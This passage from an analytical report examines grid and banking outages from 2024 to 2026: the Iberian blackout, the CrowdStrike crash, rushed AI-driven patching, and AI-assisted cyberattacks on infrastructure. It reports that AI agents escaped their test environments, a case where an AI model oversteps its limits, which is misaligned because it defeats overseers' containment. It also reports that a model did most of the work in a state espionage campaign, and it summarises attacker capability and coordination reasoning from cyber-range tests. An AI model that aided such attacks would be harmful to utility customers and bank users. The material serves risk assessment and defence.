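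Phone and internet connections got worse as batteries ran down. The internet company Cloudflare measured a drop in traffic of about 60% in Spain and 50% in Portugal soon after the blackout began. Within five hours, traffic was down about 80% in Spain and 90% in Portugal. A shop with its own generator could still lose the connection it needed for card payments. Unlike the failures at RBS and Visa, this disruption began outside the payment system, so a better fraud model or a second card from another bank would not have helped.

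### The claim that AI failed to give a warning

In *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the Iberian blackout instructive because it struck a grid with "extensive AI integration". They write that AI systems for forecasting and stability gave no early warning and became effectively unresponsive when they were most needed. If this were true, it would be the most serious AI failure recorded on a power grid.

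The paper does not name any of these systems or their operators, or specify what data the systems received or what they should have reported. Its account of the blackout cites an article about Portugal's health service, a general article on blackouts and a market-research note dated one week after the event. Its source for the claim that the data did not capture fast changes on the grid is an article from 2022, three years before the blackout. It does not cite ENTSO-E's reports or the Spanish government's report.

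The paper also reverses part of the sequence. It says a loss of about 15 GW of generation within five seconds triggered the blackout, repeating a figure that Spain's prime minister gave that evening. ENTSO-E's timeline starts with rising voltage and the loss of 355 MW near Granada, followed by two larger groups of disconnections, for a total loss of about 2 GW. The 15 GW loss came during the collapse, so it cannot have been the trigger.

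The official investigations do not support the claim. ENTSO-E's diagram of root causes includes voltage control, reactive power, protection settings, manual switching and small solar installations, but no AI system. The Spanish government's committee, Comité 28-A, whose panel included the military cyber command and the intelligence service's cryptology centre, reported no evidence of a cyberattack. ENTSO-E's board chair, Damian Cortinas, also said that nothing in the findings pointed to one, according to The Sun.

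Spanish companies may still have used machine learning that day. Forecasts of wind and solar output often rely on it, and a trading company could have used a learned model to decide when a plant should reduce production. Such a decision could have contributed to the fast changes in output after 12:32. Investigators could not explain why another 208 MW of small wind and solar plants quickly reduced output or disconnected in that minute, and distribution companies had few detailed recordings of voltage and current. These gaps mean nobody can rule out a minor role for a learned model, but they are not evidence that one failed.

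The blackout shows how hard it would be to train a model to give the missing warning. ENTSO-E describes it as the first of its kind on the European grid, so a model trained only on European records would have had no example of a cascade caused by high voltage. Developers could have simulated examples, but only if they had thought of this type of failure and known the settings of relays inside the plants. An AI controller might have switched the reactors faster than people did, but so might the simpler automatic control that the panel recommends.

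### Data centres that acted as one in Virginia

On 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand disappeared from the grid in northern Virginia. Data Center Dynamics reports that roughly 60 data centres had switched to backup power. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* found that the grid's own equipment had not disconnected any of them.

A failed device caused a short circuit on a 230 kV line. Automatic controls then tried several times to reconnect the line, and each attempt made the voltage dip again, for a total of six dips in 82 seconds. The grid's relays cleared each fault correctly in less than a tenth of a second. But many of the data centres were set to count dips. They typically switched to backup power after three within a minute and stayed on it until someone reconnected them by hand. At the third dip, 16 seconds after the first,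 about 1,260 MW of demand switched over at once and remained off the grid for hours.

The setting made sense for a single data centre, because repeated dips can mean that worse trouble is coming. But when many sites with the same rule measured the same dips, they disconnected together, as if they were one very large customer. Frequency rose to only 60.047 Hz, but voltage reached 7% above normal, and operators had to disconnect equipment to bring it down. Some of the computers may have been running AI, but a fixed counting rule disconnected them. A rule shared by learned controllers would be harder to find in advance, because no engineer would have written it down.

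NERC warned in January 2025 that such losses could grow as companies built more data centres. On 22 July 2026, another fault on a 230 kV line in the same area caused about 3,800 MW of demand to switch to backup power, the largest such loss PJM has experienced (Wharton, 2026, *Dominion Load Transfer Event*). PJM brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its operating committee, said that the relays had cleared the fault normally and that the data centres were "disconnecting too early".

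## Shared suppliers and rushed security patches, 2024 to 2026

The Virginia data centres disconnected from the grid together because they followed the same rule. Banks can also fail together when they depend on the same supplier, and one of the largest failures of recent years began with security software. None of the supplier outages described here has been traced to a learned model. In 2026, however, AI tools began finding security flaws so quickly that companies had to change their systems much more often, and a US senator's office blamed those changes for bank outages that November.

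### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its customers' Windows computers, crashing about 8.5 million of them by Microsoft's estimate. The file contained new detection rules for Falcon, a program that watches a computer for signs of an attack. CrowdStrike released new versions of Falcon itself gradually, but it sent detection rules to all customers at once to respond quickly to new methods of attack.

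In an analysis published that August, CrowdStrike traced the crash to a mismatch between the rules, which could refer to 21 fields, and Falcon, which supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules had accepted anything in the 21st field, so Falcon had never tried to read it. One of the new rules required a specific value there, and when Falcon tried to read it, it went past the end of the list into memory it was not allowed to use. CrowdStrike's program for checking rules before release had been written to expect all 21 values from Falcon, so it approved the file.

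An invalid memory access usually crashes only the program that made it. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where the same error stops the whole computer. Falcon also starts early when a computer boots, so each restart loaded the same file and crashed the computer again. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but most of the crashed computers could not run long enough to download the correction. Technicians had to start them in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand, and encrypted disks needed a recovery key first. At 15 minutes a machine, a bank with 10,000 crashed computers would need 2,500 hours of work, or more than six eight-hour days for a team of 50.

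The effect on banks varied by branch. Zonebourse's *JPMorgan déclare que la majorité des distributeurs automatiques de billets fonctionnent normalement* reports that tellers' computers failed in at least two of JPMorgan Chase's New York branches. The branches stayed open, and customers used cash machines or asked tellers to handle transactions manually. The bank would not say how many of its 16,000 cash machines were offline.

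Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud outages, estimated that the crash cost America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses, of which banks lost about $1.15 billion. Parametrix based the estimate on a model of which companies depended on CrowdStrike and what an interruption would cost them, not on the companies' accounts. It thought the crash had affected about a quarter of the 500, which implies an average loss of roughly $43 million per affected company. Delta Air Lines claimed a loss of about $500 million, so a few companies account for much of the total. The estimate excludes smaller companies and those outside the United States.

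A gradual release would have prevented most of the damage. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the affected computers and waited an hour, the file would have crashed about 85,000 computers. The other 99% would have received protection an hour later, which matters if attackers are already using the method that the new rules detect. CrowdStrike later adopted gradual releases for its rules.

People had written the rules in the file, but a learned model could cause the same mismatch. A supplier of fraud scores could send banks a model that expects 21 inputs when the banks supply only 20. If the software used a zero for the missing input instead of crashing, it could produce silent errors, as can happen when a bank restores an old fraud model.

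### Processors and cloud companies

Many banks rent much of their technology from a few processors, companies that keep their account records and handle their payments. On 2 May 2025, an internal fault at Fiserv, one of the largest processors in the United States, stopped customers of some banks from using Zelle, which Americans use to send money to friends and family. Zelle's own network was running, but those banks connected to it through Fiserv. In January 2025, a power failure at another processor, FIS, had disrupted Capital One for several days and delayed some customers' wages.

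Amazon's cloud business rents computers to thousands of companies, including banks. Early on 20 October 2025, a fault in its northern Virginia data centres disabled services around the world. Amazon keeps a directory that tells programs where on the network to find each service, and two automatic processes were updating the entry for an important database. One ran unusually slowly and wrote an old version over a new one. The other then deleted the old version as out of date, which left the entry empty, so programs could not find the database even though it was otherwise working. This kind of timing fault, called a race condition, also stopped FirstEnergy's alarms in 2003.

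Amazon restored the entry within about three hours, but services that depended on the database did not recover until the afternoon, around 15 hours after the outage began. In Britain, customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland had trouble reaching their accounts, although the fault was across the Atlantic. A bank that uses a data centre in its own country can still depend on a distant one, because cloud companies often run shared functions, such as checking logins, from a single region.

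Google's cloud failed for a different reason on 12 June 2025. Google had earlier added code to check customers' usage limits, and that day someone entered a policy with blank fields, which the code could not handle. Google's systems copied the policy to every region within seconds, and the checking program crashed in all of them. As with CrowdStrike, the faulty code had been in place for some time and did no harm until new data triggered the fault. The outage affected consumer apps most, and it disrupted banks much less than Amazon's outage did.

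AI services can fail when the companies that host them have outages. When Microsoft had a major outage in November 2026, thousands of people also reported trouble with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Cybernews' *Microsoft, banks, flights, and even 911* attributes this trouble to the Microsoft fault. A bank that relied on a hosted model to answer customers or review suspicious payments would lose access to it in the same way, even if nothing was wrong with the model.

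### More flaws and less time to test

A security patch changes a program to remove a flaw an attacker could use. Companies used to receive patches at a pace they could plan for. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice-chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told the public radio station WVTF (2026) that as recently as 2025 an organisation might find a possible flaw once a week or once a month, whereas AI agents now find hundreds.

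The security company Qualys counted more than 1,200 flaws that Microsoft addressed in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier (Vicens and Anand, Reuters, 2026). Microsoft puts many fixes into one package, so this is not the number of separate installations. But a package with 20 times as many fixes changes far more code, and if it breaks something, staff will find it harder to work out which fix was responsible.

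Bank of America has given the clearest account of what this work requires. According to International Business Times' *Bank of America Hired 1,000 Contractors to Patch Software Flaws*, the bank hired the contractors in the second quarter of 2026 to work alongside the 3,000 people it already had patching flaws. In April, Anthropic had released Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, to a small group of banks, technology companies and government agencies. The bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, put the third-quarter cost at a "couple hundred million plus", but that figure also includes work on money-laundering controls. The bank did not disclose how many flaws it had found or patched, as Global Security Mag's *Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch software vulnerabilities* notes, so outsiders cannot work out a cost per flaw.

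Finding flaws faster does not make it any quicker to test the fixes. Yuval Itzchakov of A Security, a company that sells automated attack testing, told Vicens and Anand that emergency patches now reach core systems within hours, often without full testing. They may change the operating system's kernel or network components, on which everything else depends. Haste and volume make each other worse. If each change has the same independent chance q of causing an outage, the chance of at least one outage from n changes is

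1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The table uses invented values of q.

| Changes in a month | Chance that each causes an outage | Average outages | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, fully tested | 0.1% | 0.06 | 6% |
| 1,200, fully tested | 0.1% | 1.2 | 70% |
| 1,200, partly tested | 0.5% | 6 | 99.8% |

Average outages rise a hundredfold between the first row and the last. The larger number of changes accounts for a factor of 20, and the weaker testing for a factor of five.

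Patches can also interfere with one another, and testing each one alone does not check for this. The number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 10 with five patches to 4,950 with 100. Warner said in WTVR's *Warner on recent tech outages* that many systems are not set up to take several patches at once. Old equipment can be even harder to patch, because its makers may have designed it for a few updates a year and the people who understood it may have retired.

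### JPMorgan Chase on 16 November 2026

Customers of JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, began to have trouble with their accounts on the morning of Monday 16 November. Hudson Valley Post's *Nation's Largest Bank Identifies Outage Cause, Addresses Customer's Money* reports that they could not log in, check balances or complete transfers, and that the trouble had grown by the afternoon. A teller in Texas told a customer trying to deposit a cheque that the "system was down". Reports of problems peaked at about 4 p.m. New York time, according to Cybernews, and at about 6:30 p.m. the bank said it was posting transactions normally again.

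JPMorgan Chase's spokesman, Joe Evangelisti, blamed the online banking delays on "a software bug in an on-premise hardware system" and said the problem was not a cyberattack (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026, *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*). On-premise means the equipment was at the bank's own sites, which suggests that this was not another failure of a rented cloud.

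The bank maintained throughout that customers could reach their accounts and funds, but Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* describes customers struggling to withdraw money. Both could be true if the fault affected only some systems or came and went during the day.

Nobody has published the number of customers or payments affected. By early afternoon, Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about outages, had received more than 4,000 reports about Chase, over 1,200 about Bank of America and more than 500 about Wells Fargo. Few customers report outages there, so the number affected was probably much higher, but these figures do not show by how much.

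### How the fault reached other banks

A Zelle transfer depends on both banks. When someone sends $50, the sender's bank takes the money from one account and the recipient's bank adds it to another, without Zelle holding any of it. If the recipient banks with Chase and Chase is slow, the payment is delayed, even if the sender's bank and Zelle are working normally.

A large bank is involved in a larger share of transfers than its share of accounts. Suppose a bank has 15% of all accounts and people choose recipients at random. The chance that neither the sender nor the recipient uses that bank is 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%, so the other 28% of transfers depend on it.

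Evangelisti said that the problem was not systemic and that other banks were affected only in transactions with Chase. Other companies' statements are mostly consistent with this. U.S. Bank said that its systems were not directly affected but that Zelle payments might be late, and Zelle's operator said that its network was fully operational. Bussewitz and Sweet report that Bank of America and Citigroup had no trouble with their own services. Some customers who complained about Bank of America on Downdetector may have been waiting for money from Chase.

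The accounts are not entirely consistent. Forlini (2026) writes in *'A failure of implementation'* that Bank of America and Wells Fargo had their own outages that week, and Cybernews describes limits on the two banks' online banking. Hudson Valley Post points out that Chase never claimed its bug explained every problem at other banks.

The outage was milder than the day-long stoppage that Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee simulated. JPMorgan's payments slowed for part of a day, and none of the press accounts mentions another bank running short of reserves.

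### Whether a patch caused it

A spokesperson for Warner's office told Forlini that badly implemented patches were linked to the "banking outages" and to a failure at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency. iXBT, a Russian technology news site, reports that three people familiar with a closed briefing gave a similar account. Bank executives and NSA representatives reportedly told members of Congress that AI was finding so many flaws that organisations were installing many patches at once, on systems that could not always handle them.

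If the briefing went as described, the explanation came from people who could see their own banks' records. But the public heard it only second-hand, with no details of which patch was involved or which system failed. Warner's statement of 17 November was more cautious than his spokesperson's. According to IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far*, he called his assessment preliminary, identified no individual system and established no common cause. He was also promoting his bill to regulate AI, which gave him a reason to emphasise AI's part in the outages.

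Betz (2026) reports in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* that Moynihan also blamed AI-related security patching for recent trouble at banks. Moynihan knows how much patching a large bank is doing, but he runs a competitor of JPMorgan and would not normally see JPMorgan's internal records.

According to Outlook India, an FBI official told Fox Business that investigators had traced the disruption to software JPMorgan released earlier that Monday, which affected some of the bank's systems. This is consistent with the bank's statement, since new software can contain a bug. It would also be consistent with Warner's account if the release was a security patch. But banks also release software to add features, meet new rules or fix ordinary errors, and neither JPMorgan nor the FBI official has said what this release was for. The bank's record of what the release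 contained and how staff had tested it would probably settle the question.

### Separate outages in the same week

Senior officials rejected the idea of a single cause. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told a House committee that the failures were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes", according to ABC News. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called them distinct, but he also said that company patches sometimes cause short disruptions, Vicens and Anand report. These statements do not rule out Warner's explanation, because two companies could each install a different rushed patch and break a different system. Rushed patching would then be the common cause, even though the outages involved no shared component.

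The table compares the public explanations, drawing on ABC News, IANS and Business Standard's *What we know about the online banking disruption affecting US customers*.

| Outage in November 2026 | Public explanation | Link to security patches |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft email and office services, 12 November | A technical problem during an upgrade | Microsoft has not confirmed one |
| US air traffic control, 13 November | Work on cables and a new router flooded an older network with data | Warner says there was none |
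| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | A software bug | Warner's office says yes; the bank has not confirmed it |
| NSA internal systems, reported 17 November | Scheduled routine maintenance | Warner's office says yes; the NSA has not confirmed it |
| Apple, the same week | An internal update | Apple has not confirmed one |

The air traffic failure did the most visible damage, grounding all American flights for several hours. By Warner's own account, it had nothing to do with flaws found by AI, so rushed patching cannot explain the whole series. The series may also look more unusual than it was. After the flights stopped, journalists had good reason to report smaller faults they might have ignored in a quiet week.

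Outside experts disagree about the cause of the outages. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that she was "fairly confident" that the push to fix newly found flaws was the main cause, but acknowledged that there was no conclusive proof. Aras Nazarovas, a researcher at Cybernews, thought the outages were probably unrelated. Vasant Dhar, who teaches data science at New York University, said that "no one has fully explained anything" beyond saying that patches had caused outages. A rushed patch is a plausible cause of the JPMorgan outage, but no evidence published so far shows that it was the cause.

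The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises the largest American banks, is in the best position to find out. Vicens and Anand report that the OCC and the Treasury began calling banks within minutes of the first reports, and that the OCC planned a "deep dive" to check what the banks had told it. Its head, Jonathan Gould, called the outage "an isolated incident" the next day, before that review could have got far. He appeared before the House Financial Services Committee on 1 December, but FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* reports only his remarks about the OCC's own security and mentions no finding on JPMorgan. In his written testimony, he asked Congress to address oversight of processors and other suppliers, according to EconoTimes' *Gould Asks Congress to Consider Three Changes to U.S. Bank Oversight* (2026). That request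 would not have covered a fault in the bank's own equipment.

Even if Warner's office is right, the outage may not have been an AI failure. If the model correctly identified a flaw and a hurried engineer then installed a bad fix, the failure was in the bank's testing. It would be an AI failure if the model had exaggerated the danger or written a faulty patch that people trusted. Forlini raises the first possibility, but nobody has published evidence of either.

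### Whether fast patching is worth its outages

One argument against rushing security patches is that attackers exploit few of the flaws that are disclosed. Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck told Vicens and Anand that of 100,000 flaws publicly disclosed in 2026, attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or about one in 73. A bank that rushed to fix all of them would risk disruption many times for each attack it could prevent. Jeff Collins, who runs the technology company WanAware, told Forlini that anxiety about "the theoretical risk of a breach" was behind the rush.

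The low figure is partly misleading. Some attacks remain undiscovered, and attackers may have left other flaws alone because companies patched them in time. A bank also cannot know which flaws attackers will choose. Publishing a patch can also help attackers, who can study what changed and look for companies that have not installed it. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit, told Forlini that this leaves too little time to test every update. He compared patching to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which disrupts traffic but is better than a collapse.

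A bank can compare the two risks for each flaw. Waiting d days for tests is worthwhile if

Δq · O > h · d · B

where Δq is how much the tests reduce the chance of an outage, O is the cost of an outage, h is the daily chance that someone uses the flaw against this bank, and B is the cost of a break-in. Suppose a week of testing cuts the chance of a $20 million outage from 0.5% to 0.1%. The tests are then worth $80,000. If a break-in would cost $500 million and its daily chance is 0.001%, a week's delay costs $35,000, so the bank should wait. If attackers have begun to use the flaw and the daily chance rises to 0.01%, the delay costs $350,000, and the bank should patch at once.

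The hardest number to estimate is h. AI can also help attackers exploit a flaw soon after it becomes public, which is the main reason banks rush to patch. If h rises for every flaw, a bank can safely wait in fewer cases. The cost of a break-in is also less certain than that of an outage. A bank can usually reverse a faulty patch within days, but it cannot take back customers' data once thieves have copied it.

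Forecasts also differ on whether the disruption will pass. Moynihan expects the cost to fall because "once you patch, you don't have to patch as much". Steinhauer expects the number of flaws to peak and then decline. Warner told WTVR that he fears a period of outages, but said systems will be safer in the end. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security counters in Global Security Mag that software keeps changing and each change can bring new flaws. The outcome depends on whether companies create flaws more slowly than AI finds them. AI could speed up both the creation and the discovery of flaws, because it also writes a growing share of new code.

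More staff can shorten the queue, but they also add risk. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs warns in Global Security Mag that a bank's list of unpatched flaws is a guide to where its defences are weak. He adds that Bank of America's 1,000 contractors work outside its normal controls on employees. Krell and Strand both work for companies that sell security services, as do several others who have commented on the outages, so they have some incentive to describe the problem as large and lasting.

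Power companies face the same choice with a smaller margin for error, because they cannot suspend the grid while they reverse a bad patch. A control room with a main server and a standby can patch one a few days before the other, so that a faulty update does not stop both, but the unpatched server stays open to attack during that time. Patching both at once would close the flaw sooner, but if the update were faulty, the standby could fail along with the main server, as FirstEnergy's did in 2003.

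## AI used to attack power grids and payment networks, 2024 to 2026

AI tools that find software flaws for banks and power companies can find the same flaws for attackers. By November 2026, no publicly documented attack that used AI had caused a blackout or stopped a payment network. US agencies had, however, detected unidentified hackers using AI-written programs against the kind of controllers that run power equipment. A model that helps an attacker has not necessarily failed in the sense used so far, but opening a breaker with its help cuts power to the same customers as opening it by mistake.

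### What AI could do for an attacker

An attacker has to find a way into the network, write or obtain programs that can command the equipment, and learn how the site works. To cause a large blackout, the attacker has to do all of this at many sites at about the same time. AI helps much more with some of these tasks than with others.

AI is probably best at finding flaws, but attackers have rarely failed for lack of them. The intruders in Ukraine used genuine logins, and those in Poland found default passwords. AI would make more difference against well-run companies that have already closed off these easy ways in.

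Writing programs is a greater obstacle for people without the skills. If Dragos is right, errors in the attackers' code saved the protection relays near Kyiv in 2016. A language model might have caught those errors, but the attackers would still have needed to test the program on real equipment, because a command that looks correct may have no effect on a particular device.

Attackers can take months to learn an unfamiliar site. Those in Ukraine had probably been in the companies' networks for more than six months. In Poland, the attackers explored the smaller of the two heat plants for about a week. At the larger one, however, CERT Polska traced suspicious activity, possibly by the same attackers, back to March 2025, nine months before the attack. An AI model could shorten this preparation because it can process manuals and diagrams in a language the attackers don't know within minutes.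 It would not have information that was never recorded, such as which breaker a repair crew opened that morning.

The best public evidence on coordination comes from spying. Small Wars Journal (2026) cites a Chinese state-sponsored operation that Anthropic identified in September 2025. By Anthropic's account, the attackers used its Claude model against about 30 organisations, including financial institutions, and the model did 80% to 90% of the work while people chose the targets and made the main decisions. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and some logins that Claude listed as obtained did not work. An attacker who wants a large blackout would also need many sites ready on the same day, which spying does not require.

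### Results from simulated networks

In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published results of AI attacks on two simulated networks, known as cyber ranges. One imitates a company's office network, and a full attack takes 32 steps. The other takes seven steps and ends at the controllers of an industrial plant. With the same computing budget, a model released in August 2024 completed an average of 1.7 steps on the office range, and one released in February 2026 completed 9.8. The best single run completed 22 steps, equivalent to about six of the 14 hours the institute estimated a human expert would need for the full attack. On the industrial range, the newest models averaged fewer than 1.5 of the seven steps.

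A tenfold increase in the computing budget improved results by up to 59%, so an attacker can partly make up for a lack of skill by spending more on computing. Newer models soon surpassed these results. In April, Anthropic's Mythos completed the whole office attack in three of ten attempts. It did not finish the industrial attack, but it got stuck in the office part of that range, so its ability to handle controllers was not tested. In May the institute reported that a newer version had completed the industrial range in some attempts.

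A cyber range is easier to attack than a live network because its designers make sure that a route to the target exists, nobody defends it, and setting off alarms has no consequences for the model. Suppose that three attempts in ten succeed and that half of the failures alert staff, who lock the attacker out. Each attempt then has a 30% chance of success, a 35% chance of ending the attack, and a 35% chance of leaving the attacker free to try again. The attacker eventually succeeds 30/65, or 46%, of the time, whereas without defenders it could keep trying until it succeeded.

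On a live grid, the N-1 rule, protection relays and manual switching at substations also limit the damage an intruder can do after reaching the controllers. But the tests can understate the danger too, because a real attacker can have a specialist step in wherever the model gets stuck. During 2026, several AI agents also left the environments in which companies were testing them and reached outside systems. This shows that test environments do not always contain agents, but it does not show that those agents could attack a utility.

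### Attacks on industrial controllers in 2026

A programmable logic controller is a small, rugged computer that reads sensors and operates equipment such as valves, motors and circuit breakers. Some owners connect their controllers to the internet so that staff or contractors can work on them remotely, which also lets strangers try to connect.

The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that a group linked to Iran had been disrupting controllers at American government facilities, water utilities and energy companies since at least March. The hackers connected to badly configured devices with the manufacturers' own programming software. They changed or deleted parts of the control programs and altered the readings on operators' screens. A few victims had to interrupt operations and lost money.

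At one site, the hackers loaded a program that left the equipment working but overrode the instructions that kept it within safe limits. The FBI also found changes that disabled alarms and emergency shutdowns, so equipment could become dangerous without warning to staff. FirstEnergy also lost its alarms in 2003, but by accident.

None of the methods the FBI describes requires AI. Hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard compromised at least 75 devices in an earlier campaign that began in November 2023, when AI models were far weaker. The FBI thinks the recent escalation is probably a response to the hostilities between Iran, the United States and Israel. The increase in attacks in 2026 is poor evidence that AI has made attackers more capable, because the war gave them a stronger motive.

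The clearest official evidence of AI use came on 19 August, when the NSA and four other American agencies warned that hackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as legitimate monitoring tools, against Siemens controllers in the United States (NSA, 2026). The targeted sectors included energy generation and distribution. In *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), the agencies assess that the hackers were probably studying sites and refining their methods so they could disrupt equipment later. The document reports no outage or damage.

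The agencies say that AI had "dramatically" reduced the skill and time needed to write such scripts. They give no figures for either and do not explain how they recognised the scripts as AI-generated. The weaknesses were familiar: known flaws without patches, default passwords, and controllers that anyone could reach from the internet. Taking a controller off the internet blocks that route for both AI-written and handwritten scripts. Automation may also make some intruders easier to notice. The agencies advise owners to look for activity at unusual hours and connection patterns that suggest a script rather than a person.

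Other reports from that summer are less certain. Khaleej Times' *US warns Siemens devices can be hacked* (2026) reports at least 30 incidents at water systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July. Security experts suspected Iran, but federal officials had not formally blamed it, and President Donald Trump said he did not believe Iran was involved. The Washington Free Beacon's opinion article *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy* claims that Iranian hackers shut down a British power plant for several days at around the same time. It describes the plant as relatively minor and the break-in as relatively unsophisticated, so the episode would be weak evidence about AI even if officials confirmed it.

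American officials were already worried about the grid before these attacks. Alexander Fitzsimmons, the acting under-secretary of energy, said that the grid's expansion to supply AI was giving adversaries more to attack (McDonnell, 2026, *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*). As of March 2026, the United States had avoided a large-scale breach of its grid.

### Deceived employees and stopped payments

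AI has already helped thieves steal money through payment systems, mostly by deceiving the people who send it. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong made 15 transfers worth about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated imitations of his colleagues. Unlike the thieves who robbed Bangladesh Bank, those who robbed Arup did not need to break into computers or learn how payment software worked, because an authorised employee sent the money. The loss was severe for Arup, but the payment system processed the transfers normally.

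Stopping a payment network would harm many more people. According to Small Wars Journal, Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in April 2021 that he was concerned an attack that made payments impossible to track could trigger a market collapse. A month later, criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the American East Coast, disrupting its accounting and billing and interrupting the flow of fuel. An attack on financial records can cause a physical shortage because a company that cannot record what it delivers may stop delivering even though its pumps still work.

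To stop payments across a country, an attacker would need to disable a shared network or several large banks and then keep them from recovering. The accidental failures of Visa Europe in 2018 and TARGET2 in 2020 show that a fault in one device can interrupt a network for about ten hours, but nobody was trying to undo the operators' repairs in either case.

### How large a $100 billion attack would be

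*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), estimates that an AI-enabled attack would have to leave about 100 million people without power for roughly a week to cause $100 billion of economic damage. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any grid cyberattack on record.

The arithmetic is as follows:

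100 million people × 168 hours = 16.8 billion person-hours

$100 billion / 16.8 billion = about $6 per person-hour

In Ukraine in 2015, about 225,000 customers lost power for one to six hours. If all of them lost it for six hours, the total was 1.35 million customer-hours, and the hypothetical attack is about 12,000 times as large. A customer is usually a household or business, and counting 2.5 people for each one reduces the ratio to about 5,000. Assuming a shorter outage raises it again. GovAI's comparison is roughly right in scale under any of these assumptions.

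The 2003 blackout can be used to check the estimate of $6 per person-hour. If 50 million people lost power for an average of one day, they lost 1.2 billion person-hours, which would cost $7.2 billion at that rate. Estimates of the cost to the United States ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion in 2003 prices. The hourly cost would probably rise during a week-long outage, because people can postpone a day's work, but after several days hospitals run short of generator fuel and water pumps stop. The calculation also does not include the value of lives lost.

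An ordinary cascading failure would end too soon for an attacker seeking a prolonged blackout. Spain, for example, restored its transmission grid in less than 16 hours in April 2025. GovAI therefore considers two ways to prolong a blackout: physically damaging critical equipment, or starting a cascade and then preventing operators from restoring power. It finds that attackers are limited mainly by operational capacity, meaning the ability to combine many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets, rather than by any single technical step.

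GovAI concludes from this that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly precautions against it. An AI system that let low-skilled attackers do that much damage to a grid would probably pose more serious dangers in other fields. The most capable states may already be able to carry out such an attack, but outside a war, fear of retaliation or escalation seems to restrain them. It is therefore unclear how much the risk would rise if AI made the attack easier.

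The argument about states is weaker during a war, because a government already under bombardment has less reason to fear escalation. The FBI links the 2026 attacks to open hostilities. Iran's hackers have shown nothing close to the capacity GovAI describes, but AI could matter more for a country at war that has the motive to attack and lacks the skilled staff.

GovAI finds an attack causing $10 billion in damage qualitatively easier than the larger attack and thinks it may be a more useful threshold for precautions. At $6 per person-hour without power, $10 billion corresponds to 70 million people losing power for a day, or 10 million for a week. The first case resembles the 2003 blackout. An attacker who could set off a similar cascade might cause that much damage without destroying equipment or interfering with efforts to restore power, avoiding one of the hardest parts of the larger attack.

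### Reaching many sites on the same day

If an attack needs many sites to fail together, a small increase in the success rate at each site can greatly increase the attack's chance of success. Suppose an attacker must disable at least 50 of 60 sites. If each attempt has an independent 70% chance of success, the attacker will disable 42 on average and has only a 1.4% chance of reaching 50. If AI raises the chance at each site to 85%, the chance of reaching 50 rises to 72%. A test that measured success at one site would show a modest improvement and give little warning of this larger change.

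An attacker who prepares at many sites is also more likely to be discovered. If each of 100 intrusions has a 2% chance of alerting someone, the chance that all stay hidden is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. After one alert, companies that share warnings can search for the same intruder elsewhere. An attacker can run 100 copies of an AI agent without hiring 100 specialists, but a mistake by any one copy may reveal the plan.

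Shared equipment lets attackers avoid much of this work. A shared password helped the intruders disable communications at 30 Polish wind and solar farms. In 2017, malware called NotPetya spread by itself from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world, and the White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. CrowdStrike's faulty update was an accident, but it showed how many computers a single supplier can reach. These cases mostly involved office computers, though, and grid controls vary more from site to site. GovAI's limit is therefore probably weakest where power companies use the same controllers, configured the same way.

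### Models of expected loss

Instead of asking whether one extreme attack is possible, a risk model estimates the losses from a type of attack over an average year. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models. Each multiplies four quantities:

R = N · F · P · D

where:

- R is the expected loss in a year;
- N is the number of groups that attempt the attack;
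- F is the number of attempts that each group makes in a year;
- P is the chance that an attempt succeeds;
- D is the damage from a success.

P in turn depends on every stage of the attack. If an attack has ten stages and each works 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 11% of the time. If each stage works 90% of the time, that rises to 35%, so AI can make a difference without transforming any single stage.

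Murray and colleagues first estimated each quantity for attackers who use little or no AI, then estimated how it would change if attackers had a model with a given score on two tests, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine security experts made these estimates for one of the models, in two rounds with a discussion in between. Language models simulating experts produced estimates on a larger scale, and one human expert checked them for implausible values. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available at the time increased the expected loss. In the estimates, AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or increase the number of attacks more than their success rate.

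In one scenario, a group at the second-highest of five levels of ability disrupts infrastructure. Murray and colleagues examine whether AI would let these attackers move to larger and better-defended targets. The invented figures below show why small and large utilities need separate estimates.

| Target | Groups | Attempts each a year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Successes a year | Expected loss a year |
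|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
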